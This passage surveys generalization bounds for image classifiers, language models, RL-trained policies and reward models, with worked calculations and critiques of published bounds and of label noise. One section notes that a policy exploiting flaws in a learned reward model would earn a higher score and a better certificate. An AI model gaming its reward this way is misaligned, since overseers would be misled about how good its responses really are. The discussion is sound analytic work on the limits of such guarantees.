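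Than and Phan applied this to 30 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, the largest with 645 million weights. With 200 regions around randomly chosen points, their limits ranged from 40.1% to 55.9% at a stated confidence of 95%. ResNet-50, a standard network, had a training error of 13.1%, a test error of 23.9% and a limit of 49.8%. When they based the regions on a separate set of images, the limit fell to 39.6%.

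These numbers are much lower than the compression bounds for ImageNet, but Than and Phan's formula fails when applied to the random-label experiments. The penalty with the random regions is 36.7 points for every network, because it depends only on the images. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels had a training error of 4.8%, so the formula would limit its true error to about 41.5%, but its true error is 99.9%. The theorem therefore can't hold for networks trained on the same sample used to compute the bound.

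The proof goes wrong where it fixes the trained network and then treats the training examples in each region as independent draws. Given the network, the examples are no longer independent, because the network was fitted to them. The step would be valid for a network chosen without the sample, but then all 1.28 million images would be held-out data, and Hoeffding's inequality would add only 0.1 points to the observed error instead of 36.7. The 30 test errors fall below their limits, but this is weak evidence for the method, because adding 37 points to the training error would give a number above the test error of almost any well-trained classifier.

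*Bound to Disagree* had already found the method uninformative on smaller datasets. The method gave similar limits for MNIST (86.6%) and CIFAR-10 (90.6%), even though CIFAR-10 is much harder.

#### Using a surrogate

*Bound to Disagree* obtains a guarantee for an unmodified network by comparing it with a surrogate, another model that already has a good bound. Let $f$ be the network that the developer wants to use and $h$ the surrogate. Whenever $f$ is wrong, either $h$ is wrong too or the two models give different answers. Therefore

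$$R(f) \le R(h) + \Pr\big[f(x) \ne h(x)\big].$$

Estimating the probability of disagreement doesn't require labels. The developer runs both models on inputs that neither has seen, counts the disagreements, and uses the binomial distribution to calculate an upper limit on that probability. A PAC-Bayes bound, a compression bound or a held-out test can limit the surrogate's own error. The developer has to allow for the chance that either limit fails. $f$ can have any architecture and any training method.

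The experiments used a small convolutional network on MNIST, with a test error of 0.5%, and an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with a test error of 5.8%. At the confidence level set for each of the bounds, 99%, the limits were:

| Source of the surrogate's bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test after training on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |

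A bound based on weight norms, which was also computed for comparison, was about 300 million percent on MNIST and far larger on CIFAR-10.

Disagreement accounts for a large part of these limits. The compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 had a bound of 20.2%, and disagreement with the original network $f$ added another 15 points. Some of those points overstate the error of $f$, because the formula counts every disagreement against $f$, even when $f$ is right and the surrogate is wrong. A surrogate with a much higher error than the original must disagree with it often, so the method can't give a tight bound for a very accurate network without a surrogate that is nearly as accurate.

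The best results again came from a held-out test. Unlike testing $f$ directly, using a surrogate allows $f$ to train on all the labelled data, including the examples that test the surrogate. But measuring disagreement took about 9,000 CIFAR-10 images. If the developer had labels for those images and $f$ misclassified 5.8% of them, Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper limit of 7.4% on its error rate at 99% confidence, less than half the best surrogate bound.

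The method makes most sense when inputs are much easier to get than labels, as they are for reward models. A language model can write any number of response pairs, and checking whether two reward models prefer different responses requires no human labels. The pairs still have to come from the same distribution as the comparisons used to bound the surrogate's error. A developer could also measure disagreement on pairs from an optimized policy, but the method adds that disagreement to a bound on the surrogate's error, and the developer would have no such bound for those pairs.

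## How far do meaningful bounds now reach for language models?

Language models are harder to bound than image classifiers. They have far more weights, the words in a document depend on one another, and the training loss, like a reward model's, has no upper limit. Bounds that overcome all three difficulties first appeared in 2023. By 2026 there was one for a language model trained by reinforcement learning, the method used in the last step of RLHF.

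A language model reads text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that followed. If $p$ was one half, the loss is 1 bit. GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and a model that gave them all the same probability would have a loss of 15.62 bits on every token. Most papers in this area call a bound non-vacuous if it is below this loss.

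### Whole documents

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated each document as one example, because documents can be independent draws even though the tokens inside them are not. They bounded the average loss per token on a new document from the same source, which was OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens.

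To give the loss an upper limit, they mixed the model's predictions $p_\theta$ with uniform guessing over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

$$p_h = (1-\alpha)\,p_\theta + \frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, GPT-2's loss on any token is at most 18.9 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token.

The compression bound then applies, but it is useful only for a model with a very short description. For ordinary GPT-2 the bound is 70.76 bits per token, which is too high to be useful. Lotfi and colleagues therefore trained a new model from random weights using a method they call SubLoRA. It changes each large weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices, as in the fine-tuning method low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, two thin matrices of width 4 contain 8,000 numbers instead of a million. SubLoRA generates those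 numbers from an even shorter list, as in the subspace method for image classifiers, and only that list counts toward the penalty.

For a GPT-2 with 124 million weights, this gave a limit of 12.12 bits per token. The limit on the top-1 error, the share of tokens for which the model's first choice is wrong, was 96.4%. The penalty accounts for only a small part of these limits. They are high mainly because compression made the model much worse. On fresh text the compressed model had a loss of 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for ordinary GPT-2, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

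Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models got better bounds, which would be surprising if extra weights simply allowed more memorization, but the evidence is thin. Models with 354 to 849 million weights had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, at most 0.17 bits better than the small model's, and their top-1 bounds were sometimes better and sometimes worse. The larger models were tuned less, so more tuning might have improved their bounds. Shuffling the tokens in each training sequence had a clearer effect. It worsened the bounds and made the top-1 bound vacuous, so the bounds do respond to structure in the text.

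### Counting tokens instead

The penalty shrinks as the number of examples grows, and a collection of text has far more tokens than documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an example. This gives 9 billion examples in OpenWebText and 1.2 trillion in Amber, a larger collection.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly, because tokens are not independent. But at each point in a document, a fixed model has some average loss over the tokens the writer might choose next. The difference between that average and the loss on the token actually written has an expected value of zero whatever the earlier text was, though the earlier text may affect how widely the difference varies. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits how far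 a martingale can drift. For losses with a known range, this limit is as tight as the one Hoeffding's inequality gives for independent examples.

Dividing the failure probability among models as before, with a share $P(h)$ for model $h$, gives the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 p_h(X_i \mid x_{<i})\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big] \le -\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \log_2 p_h(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

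Here $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$, $\hat\Delta$ is a kind of average of the loss's range at each token, and $m$ is the number of tokens.

Because there are so many tokens, the model can have a much longer description. It no longer needs special training, and rounding the weights of an existing model is enough. All the limits below except the first come from token-level bounds.

| Model | Compression | Limit on loss, bits per token | Limit on top-1 error |
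|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | SubLoRA, whole documents | 12.12 | 96% |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | SubLoRA | 10.49 | 90% |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | rounding only | 7.61 | 75% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | rounding to 2 bits per weight | 4.28 | 48% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | rounding to 2 bits per weight | 4.52 | 48% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | rounding to 2 bits per weight | 6.14 | 56% |

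Uniform guessing gives a loss of 14.97 bits per token for the LLaMA2 models, which have a smaller vocabulary than GPT-2. The rounded models can write, as shown by a sample from the rounded GPT-2, which is a fluent but invented news report about omega-3 fatty acids. A sample from the SubLoRA model begins "th he the startedt at its".

The bounds get worse as LLaMA2 gets larger because the penalty grows with the number of bits needed to store the weights. Seventy billion weights at 2 bits each take 140 billion bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the penalty on the top-1 error is about 20 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the 7-billion-weight model. The largest model predicts text better, but not by enough to offset its larger penalty. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 2 raises its bound from 6.14 to 7.33 bits.

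#### The same contexts, with new next tokens

The left side of the formula averages the loss over the contexts already in the dataset and redraws only the next token, so it is not the loss on new documents. If a document contains the words "The committee voted to", the bound covers the different ways its author might have continued. It doesn't cover a document about something else or a user's prompt, because those are new contexts.

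Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the quantity is still informative. The next token is often hard to predict even when the context is known, so memorizing the original continuation isn't enough for a low loss. They also estimated the quantity for four sizes of GPT-2 and found a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on other language tasks. But that is only four models, and larger versions of GPT-2 are better at nearly everything, so almost any measure that improves with size would show a strong correlation.

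The chat versions of LLaMA2 show that this loss has little to do with the quality of answers. They had worse bounds than the base models (4.54 bits instead of 4.28 for the smallest) because fine-tuning for dialogue, which isn't meant to improve the prediction of web pages, made them worse at it.

### Do larger models get better bounds?

Azuma's inequality allows for the loss on every token to vary across its whole range, but real losses vary less. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that uses the observed variation in the losses. This version still bounds the loss on redrawn next tokens in familiar contexts.

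They assume that developers follow a well-known rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation, which is to train on about 20 tokens for each weight. The number of weights $N$ divided by the number of tokens $D$ is then always about 1/20. If each weight takes $b$ bits after rounding, the description costs about

$$\mathcal C = \frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2$$

nats per token. The loss of the rounded and smoothed model exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

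$$\mathcal C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C} + \sqrt{2\mathcal C} + (\text{extra training loss from rounding}),$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The largest term is proportional to $\mathcal C$, whereas Azuma's inequality gives a term proportional to its square root. This helps because $\mathcal C$ is small. With 3 bits per weight it is about 0.10, and its square root is about 0.32.

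For a typical model, Finzi and colleagues put the four terms at roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, about 1.8 in total. Adding the training loss of around 2 nats gives a bound of about 3.8 nats per token (5.5 bits), compared with about 11 nats for uniform guessing.

They then computed the bound for Pythia, a family of open models with published training data, at 4 bits per weight and 99% confidence. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it did not round properly. The bound fell steadily as the models grew. Its two largest terms depend only on $\mathcal C$ and the vocabulary, so they stayed the same, and the improvement came from lower training loss, less variation between tokens and less damage from rounding.

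Finzi and colleagues also argue that $\mathcal C$ itself should fall in larger models, because a model may contain much less information than its weights could hold. To estimate that information, they consider a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each piece of training text using the current model, and both then train on that piece in the same way, so their models stay identical. By the end, the receiver has both the dataset and the trained model. The length of the message is the total loss during training. Subtracting the bits that the final model would need to encode the same data gives an estimate of the information in the model. For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights.

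The estimate gave looser bounds than rounding for every Pythia model, and the trend suggests that it would become the better method between 20 and 30 billion weights. It is also not quite a proof, because a shorter encoding of the data might exist for someone who has the final model, and the model would then contain more information than the subtraction gives. Finzi and colleagues describe this part as an estimate. They also remark that bounding the quality of the text a model writes may be more relevant than bounding its loss on text written by people.

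### A low bar

Uniform guessing is an easy standard to beat, so Lotfi and colleagues also computed their bound for simple tables of word statistics. On OpenWebText, the limit was 11.3 bits for a table of how often each token occurs and 10.5 bits for a table of which tokens follow which. GPT-2's limit of 7.61 bits therefore shows that it has learned more than these tables contain. The SubLoRA model's limit of 10.49 bits is barely lower than the second table's, so it shows almost no learning beyond the tables. The original document-level limit of 12.12 bits is worse than even the first table's.

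The standard also varies between papers. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) bounds the error of a prompt instead of a set of weights. The language model stays fixed while an automatic search looks for the instruction that makes it do a task best. The penalty is smaller for instructions to which a language model assigns a higher probability, which favours short, natural wording. The task was to decide whether online comments are hate speech, with 150 to 300 labelled examples. The best result, from the prompt "Is this hate speech?", was an upper limit of 46.8% on the error at 90% confidence. The prompt's error on test data was 11.2%.

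On a yes-or-no task, any error bound of 50% or more is vacuous, although Madras and colleagues set the threshold for a trivial bound at 100%. Two of their bounds, 88.2% and 69.5%, are therefore vacuous. Their best bound is just under 50%, and they say it is probably not low enough to be useful. A held-out test with 160 fresh examples and the same 11.2% error would give a bound of about 20%.

*Bound to Disagree* has the opposite inconsistency. It lists Than and Phan's bound as vacuous in its comparison of methods, although its own calculation of that bound for MNIST gave an error of 86.6%, slightly better than the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits. The paper also uses surrogates to certify unmodified GPT-2 and DistilBERT (a smaller language model) classifiers that label Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Like reward models, these are language models fine-tuned to judge text.

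#### Sparse features

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, tried to replace the number of weights with the number of concepts a model uses. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and counted the features that were ever active on a sample of text. Their limit for GPT-2 was 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. For Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, it was 13.60, compared with 17.97.

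These numbers are non-vacuous by the usual definition but do little to support the theory. Nearly all the features in GPT-2's dictionary were active (24,399 of 24,576). The penalty of about 7 bits comes from a loose formula for the number of ways to choose the active features. Choosing 24,399 features to keep is the same as choosing 177 to leave out, and counting it that way would cut the penalty to about 1.4 bits. The penalty also barely changed when the input was random tokens instead of English (6.95 bits instead of 6.96), so it can't explain why GPT-2 does well on English and badly on random tokens.

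Both the model and the autoencoder were fixed before the test data arrived, so a held-out bound would also have been valid. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that it would be tighter, but defend their bound as an explanation. With their 70,000 test sequences, Hoeffding's inequality would add less than 0.1 bits to GPT-2's observed loss.

### A bound for reinforcement learning

The result closest to RLHF is the 2026 bound by Zhu and colleagues for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a program scores each response, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average reward that the trained model earns on new prompts.

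This is difficult because the model writes its responses at random. In a bound for next-token loss, the text is the same for every candidate model. Here, each candidate has its own distribution over a huge number of possible responses, so the proof needs a source of randomness that all the candidates share.

#### Fixing the noise in advance

A standard trick moves the randomness outside the model. At each step, the model gives every token $v$ a score $\ell_v$, and ordinary sampling picks $v$ with probability proportional to $e^{\ell_v/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. Instead, one can draw a random number $\xi_v = -\ln(-\ln u_v)$ for every token, with $u_v$ uniform between 0 and 1, and pick the token with the largest

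$$\frac{\ell_v}{\tau} + \xi_v.$$

Each token then wins with exactly the same probability as before. With two tokens, the difference between the two random numbers follows the logistic distribution, so at a temperature of 1, a token that leads by one point wins 73% of the time. Ordinary sampling gives the same probability, $\sigma(1)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model.

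If all the random numbers for a response are drawn before the model starts writing, the prompt and those numbers completely determine the model's response. The numbers have the same distribution for every model, so a prompt together with its random numbers can take the place of a labelled example in an ordinary bound. The method also covers multi-step tasks, such as querying a database, if the database always returns the same result for the same query.

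#### Two sources of error

Suppose there are $m$ prompts, the model writes $n$ responses to each, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. The average reward in this sample, $\hat J(h)$, can differ from the true average $J(h)$ for two reasons. The prompts may be easier than usual, which Zhu and colleagues call extrinsic error, or the model may have been lucky with its responses to them, which they call intrinsic error. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each and dividing the failure probability among models by the length of their descriptions gives

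$$J(h) \ge \hat J(h) - \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2 + 2\ln C(h) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all models $h$ at once. $C(h)$ is the number of bits needed to describe how $h$ differs from the pretrained model. The 1 in the first bracket comes from the choice of prompts and the $1/\sqrt n$ from the choice of responses. With 64 responses per prompt, the allowance for lucky responses is only an eighth of the allowance for easy prompts.

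#### Teacher, student and rounding

The formula depends on the description of the final model, not on how anyone found it. Zhu and colleagues take advantage of this with a procedure in three stages, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights:

1. They train a teacher by reinforcement learning with an ordinary LoRA adapter, a set of additional weights that is much too large for a good bound.
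2. They train a student, which is the same pretrained model with a tiny adapter. The student writes responses, and the teacher provides a target for each token. The adapter has 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in all.
3. They round each of these numbers to one of five levels.

The student's adapter fits in less than a kilobyte, and the student reached 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Training the tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning, instead of by distillation in the second stage, made the bounds about 15% worse on average. An ordinary LoRA adapter on the same model gave vacuous bounds however coarsely it was rounded.

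They measured accuracy on 4,096 randomly chosen prompts in each domain, with 64 responses per prompt. Using this sample requires an extra deduction of 2.2 percentage points. The last column below shows the total deduction from their formula at 95% confidence.

| Task | Examples | Adapter, bits | Total deduction, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
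| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

This agrees with the reported results, in which the lower bounds on accuracy were 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the pretrained model's. Beating the pretrained model is a much more demanding standard than beating random guessing, and it shows that training improved accuracy on new prompts.

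Some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format rather than from better reasoning. On the database task, rewards ran from $-1$ to 1, and the checker gave $-1$ to any answer in the wrong format. The pretrained model averaged 0.04 and the student 0.64.

#### Limits of scale, shift and usefulness

Zhu and colleagues name two limitations. The bound doesn't apply to prompts from a different distribution than the training prompts unless there are labelled data from the new source. Also, nobody has shown that much larger models can do well with such small adapters.

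The bound also works only where a held-out test would work better. With 10,000 examples instead of several hundred thousand, the bound would require a deduction of 39 points even for the smallest of the four adapters. In this experiment, training left most of the examples unused and therefore available for a test. Each training run used 64 prompts per update for 200 updates, or 12,800 prompts. Six runs, one for each of three learning rates in two stages, could have used at most 76,800 prompts, less than a fifth of the smallest dataset. A test on 4,096 of the unused prompts would have required a deduction of only 1.9 points, and it could have certified the more accurate teacher.

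### The reward earned and the reward itself

The theorem applies to any reward function with a known range, as long as the function is fixed before the prompts are drawn. A developer could therefore replace the checker with a learned reward model whose scores run from 0 to 1. (If the reward model's training comparisons used the same prompts, the proof would need an additional penalty.) The theorem would guarantee that the policy's average score on new prompts is at least, say, 0.8.

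That guarantee would hold whether or not the scores were right. The prompts, responses, scores and bound would be the same whether people's true rating of every response equalled its score or 1 minus its score. In the second case, the policy's average true rating would be at most 0.2.

Writing $\hat r$ for the learned score and $r^*$ for the true rating, and averaging over new prompts and the policy's responses to them,

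$$\mathbb E[r^*] = \mathbb E[\hat r] - \mathbb E[\hat r - r^*].$$

The theorem gives a lower bound on $\mathbb E[\hat r]$, the average reward that the policy earns, but no bound on $\mathbb E[\hat r - r^*]$, the average amount by which the reward model overrates the policy's responses. Training raises $\hat r$, which it can do by improving the responses or by favoring ones that the reward model overrates. A policy that exploits a flaw in the reward model would therefore score higher and receive a better certificate.

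Checkers also have flaws. A program can pass every test supplied with a task and fail on other inputs, yet it is still counted as a success in the bound. But when a mathematics problem has a known answer, passing the check is close to being correct, so a guarantee about the reward is nearly a guarantee about the answers. With a learned reward model, the main doubt is whether the score matches what people want.

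The theorem does meet one requirement for an RLHF certificate, because it covers the trained policy's own responses, however much training has changed them. Its sample consists of responses from the final policy, so only the prompts have to keep coming from the same source. Grading that sample is practical with a checker, which can automatically handle the 262,144 responses in each domain. To get the same guarantee for true ratings, people would have to judge responses from the final policy.

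## What can such a bound say about a reward model on familiar data?

The bound for reinforcement learning limits how low a policy's average reward can be, but not how far the reward model's scores can differ from what people want. That difference is easiest to study on familiar data, meaning new comparisons from the training distribution, before anyone has optimized a policy. On this data a reward model is a binary classifier of pairs, so any bound for binary classifiers applies to it if the comparisons meet the bound's assumptions.

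### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 100,000 independent comparisons and fine-tunes a pretrained language model into a reward model that misorders 28% of them. The penalty in the compression bound counts only the bits in the update, as long as the pretraining data did not include these comparisons. This can be hard to confirm for a public preference dataset, because the web pages used for pretraining may include a copy.

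For an update of $C$ bits, the penalty at 95% confidence is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln 20}{200{,}000}}.$$

With 1,000 bits, the numerator is about 696 and the penalty is 5.9 percentage points, so the true pairwise error is at most about 34%.

| Length of the update | Penalty | Limit with 28% training error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 5.9 points | 33.9% |
| 8,000 bits | 16.7 points | 44.7% |
| 11,500 bits | 20.0 points | 48.0% |
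| 100,000 bits | 58.9 points | vacuous |
| 10,000,000 bits | 589 points | vacuous |

Ten million bits is 1.25 megabytes, or 625,000 numbers of 16 bits each. That is a modest size for a fine-tuning update, but the bound would be vacuous even with zero training error. It should be vacuous, because 100,000 bits are enough to store the right answer to every comparison. To keep the penalty under 20 points, the update has to fit in about 11,500 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes.

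That is less than the new scoring layer usually takes up. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a common shortcut of freezing the language model and training only this last layer. If the layer has 4,096 weights of 16 bits each, its penalty is 48 points and the bound is vacuous. Rounding each weight to 2 bits would lower the penalty to 17 points, though the reward model might no longer work.

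A non-vacuous bound looks achievable. The tiny adapters that Zhu and colleagues trained took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. At that size, the penalty here would be 11 to 17 percentage points, so a reward model with 28% training error would have an upper limit on its error of between 39% and 45%. Whether such a small adapter can reach that training error on human preferences is an open question.

The held-out bound is still far better, with a margin of 1.2 points from 10,000 comparisons. The compression bound would have a penalty that small only if the update fit in 39 bits.

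A training-data bound has a larger penalty when labels are scarce, even though scarcity is the usual argument for using one. With 500 comparisons, setting aside 100 for a test gives a margin of 12.2 points. A compression bound on all 500 matches that margin only if the update can be encoded in 17 bits or fewer. That is enough to pick one of 131,072 candidates listed in advance, such as different wordings of an instruction to an AI judge, but not enough to encode ordinary fine-tuning.

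The case for the compression bound is stronger when the developer has reused a test set too often. A developer who designs each new version after looking at the last version's test results gradually fits the test set, and a simple correction for the number of versions doesn't account for this. The compression bound holds for every model in the code at once, so it stays valid however often the developer retrains on the same comparisons. It could also be useful if the original annotators are no longer available and nobody kept a test set. In most other cases, the developer would learn more from a few hundred new labels.

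### Published bounds for reward models

Several papers prove generalization bounds for reward models, or for closely related models, on data from the training distribution. A literature search up to December 2026 found no paper that computes a training-data bound for a reward model trained on comparisons of language-model responses. The closest computed results are the certificates of Lamb and colleagues for AI judges. Putting values into the published formulas shows why computed bounds for reward models are missing.

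#### PAC-Bayes theorems

*Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. It applies a standard PAC-Bayes theorem to the difference between a step's score, from 0 to 1, and its label, which is 0 or 1. The theorem assumes that labelled steps are independent, but in the training data the paper describes, successive examples are longer and longer beginnings of the same solution.

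For one fixed network, the penalty depends on the prior probability of its exact weights, which Song and colleagues say is rarely known. They replace it with a term proportional to the number of non-zero weights, assuming that a reward model needs only a few. But in one model they examined, which has 7.11 billion weights, 97% were larger than 0.0001 in magnitude, and in the other four the share was over 99%. They do not compute the bound. If we set its unspecified constant to 1 and assume 800,000 labelled steps, the formula gives about 313 for the 7.11-billion-weight model, even though the error cannot exceed 1.

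Song and colleagues use the share of near-zero weights only as a rough guide to which models generalize better. Their evidence is a comparison of five models, two of which have identical figures. With one exception, the models with more near-zero weights had lower test error. The reported test errors are also strangely high, with cross-entropies between 2.78 and 4.43, whereas a model that gave every step a score of 0.5 would average 0.69.

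The paper then uses its bound to predict how often a system will choose a correct solution from many candidates. This step requires a limit on the error for every candidate, but the PAC-Bayes theorem limits only the average error. The average can be 0.05 even if the scores for one candidate in twenty are off by 1, the largest possible error, and a system that picks the highest score will tend to pick a candidate whose score is too high.

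Liu and colleagues bound pairwise error directly. In their method, VRM, the network computes a probability distribution over hidden variables for each comparison. Some of the variables represent how much different goals matter for the prompt, and others represent features of each response. The reward model draws values from these distributions and calculates the scores from them. For $N$ independent comparisons, the theorem is

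$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{D + \ln(1/\delta) + \tfrac52\ln N + 8}{2N-1}},$$

where $D$ adds up, over all the comparisons, the KL divergence of the hidden variables from a fixed prior.

This bound can never be below 50%. If the hidden variables came straight from the prior, the chosen and rejected responses would have features from the same distribution, and the model would be wrong at least half the time. A lower error requires the hidden variables' distributions to differ from the prior. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, lowering an error probability by $a$ requires a KL divergence of at least $2a^2$. Reducing the training error from 50% to 20% therefore requires an average of at least 0.18 nats per comparison. $D$ is then at least $0.18N$ and the penalty is at least 30 percentage points, so the bound is at least 50%. The same calculation works for any training error and any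 amount of data.

The penalty also leaves out the network weights, where a model would memorize its training data. Liu and colleagues conclude that their method has a tighter bound than an ordinary reward model, but they don't calculate either bound. The test results they report are more informative, with a pairwise error of 7.6% for VRM and 11.0% for an ordinary reward model on a cleaned set of UltraFeedback comparisons.

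#### Bounds from the shape of the data

Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, follow the training process instead of adding a penalty for the learned model. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy contains an implicit reward model that scores a response in proportion to how much training has raised the logarithm of its probability. The reward margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, so an error is a margin of zero or less.

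Their setting has $K$ human values, such as willingness to take risks. For each value there are two clusters of prompts, one that agrees with it and one that opposes it, with $Q$ training examples per cluster. After a certain amount of training, the error is at most

$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}.$$

With ten values, this is about 7,500% at 500 examples per cluster, 5.5% at 875 and 0.4% at 1,000. Im and Li conclude that ten values need more than 875 examples each.

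The formula holds only with a certain probability, and the theorem gives that too. It is 1 minus a quantity that is at least

$$8KQ^{9/4}e^{-Q^{3/4}/256}.$$

For ten values and 875 examples, this quantity is about 180 million, so the theorem as stated guarantees nothing. The quantity falls below 1 only with about 161,000 examples per cluster, or more than three million in total.

The assumptions are also very favourable. Each response is a single token, training changes only the last layer, and all the prompts in a cluster have the same right answer. The clusters are Gaussian and the values point in perpendicular directions. With 875 examples, the distance between the centres of two opposing clusters must be at least 1,900 times the spread of either cluster in any one direction, so a single example from each would be enough to tell them apart.

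Im and Li tested parts of this account on real language models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the representations of statements expressing different personality traits were nearly perpendicular after subtracting what they had in common. Test error rose almost linearly with the number of traits in three models. These experiments support the claim that more varied values are harder to learn, but they don't test the bound.

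#### Bounds on the weights

In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier bounds as impossible to compute. Some require the complexity of the class of reward functions or the true parameters, which nobody knows. Others include a constant that stays the same regardless of the amount of data. Their bound limits the distance between the learned weights and the true ones, and one version depends only on the learned weights.

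Chen and colleagues assume that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true reward exactly, and that the network's scores and their derivatives stay within known limits. They also need a quantity $\alpha$ to be positive, which means that any small change to the weights must alter the difference in scores for at least one comparison in the dataset. They acknowledge that the bound gives no guarantee if $\alpha$ is zero.

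For a large reward model, $\alpha$ is zero. With 100,000 comparisons, the requirement can hold in at most 100,000 independent directions, but a model with a billion trainable weights has a billion independent directions. More data would not always help, because in many networks some changes to the weights leave the output unchanged for every possible input.

The paper's experiment used a reward model with 84 weights for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and took its preference labels from a known reward function. After training on 100 comparisons, the model was 73% accurate. Adding 50 comparisons chosen at random raised accuracy to 77%, while adding 50 chosen to increase $\alpha$ raised it to 96%. This is good evidence that the theory helps with choosing data. The paper reports accuracies and correlations for these models, but no value for the bound.

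Two papers extend classical theory to preferences. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) relates the learnability of a class of reward functions to the VC dimension of the comparisons it can produce. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* uses a similar measure for groups of reward models whose votes should match the split of opinion among people. Neither approach is well suited to a percentage guarantee. Even for a single scoring layer with 4,096 weights, the VC formula with its constant set to 1 adds about 41 percentage points to the error bound at 100,000 comparisons.

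### How noisy are the labels?

All the limits on pairwise error given so far concern disagreement with recorded labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that a label reveals what people want only if the annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and combining annotators recovers the true signal. The paper argues that these assumptions hold to varying degrees, and that the field has no good way to tell how well they hold for a given label.

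People sometimes change their preference when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. Agreement was 58.6% in cases where they had originally found one response only slightly better. If each choice independently matches a person's settled preference with probability $p$, two choices agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 68% then implies that $p$ is 80%, so one label in five is wrong by the annotator's own standard. This is a rough estimate because the sample is small.

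Agreement between people depends on the task and on how researchers ask the question:

- *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected labels from three experts for each of 5,651 comparisons. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the comparisons.
- *TaP* (2025) found agreement of nearly 80% on 300 prompts when annotators could also declare a tie.
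- *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons on a five-point scale, and found that the two experts assigned to each one disagreed 50.1% of the time.
- In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), most disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two annotators both picked a side, they agreed well.

A perfect model would always pick the response that most experts prefer, so it could match a single expert more often than two experts match each other. The 71.4% agreement between experts in the study of research reports therefore doesn't necessarily set a practical upper limit on the accuracy of models trained on its labels, as the study claims, and doesn't show that the study's own model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. If experts split 82.7% to 17.3% on every comparison, two of them agree 71.4% of the time, and the perfect model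 matches one of them 82.7% of the time. If they are unanimous on 43% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, the perfect model matches one of them only 71.4% of the time. Its pairwise error against a single expert's labels could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 29%.

In the worked example, a reward model with an error of 28% could be almost perfect or about 11 points worse than perfect. A developer who knew the noise rate could correct for it. If every label is wrong with the same probability $\eta$, independently of the reward model's mistakes, then

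$$R_{\text{label}} = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,R_{\text{true}}.$$

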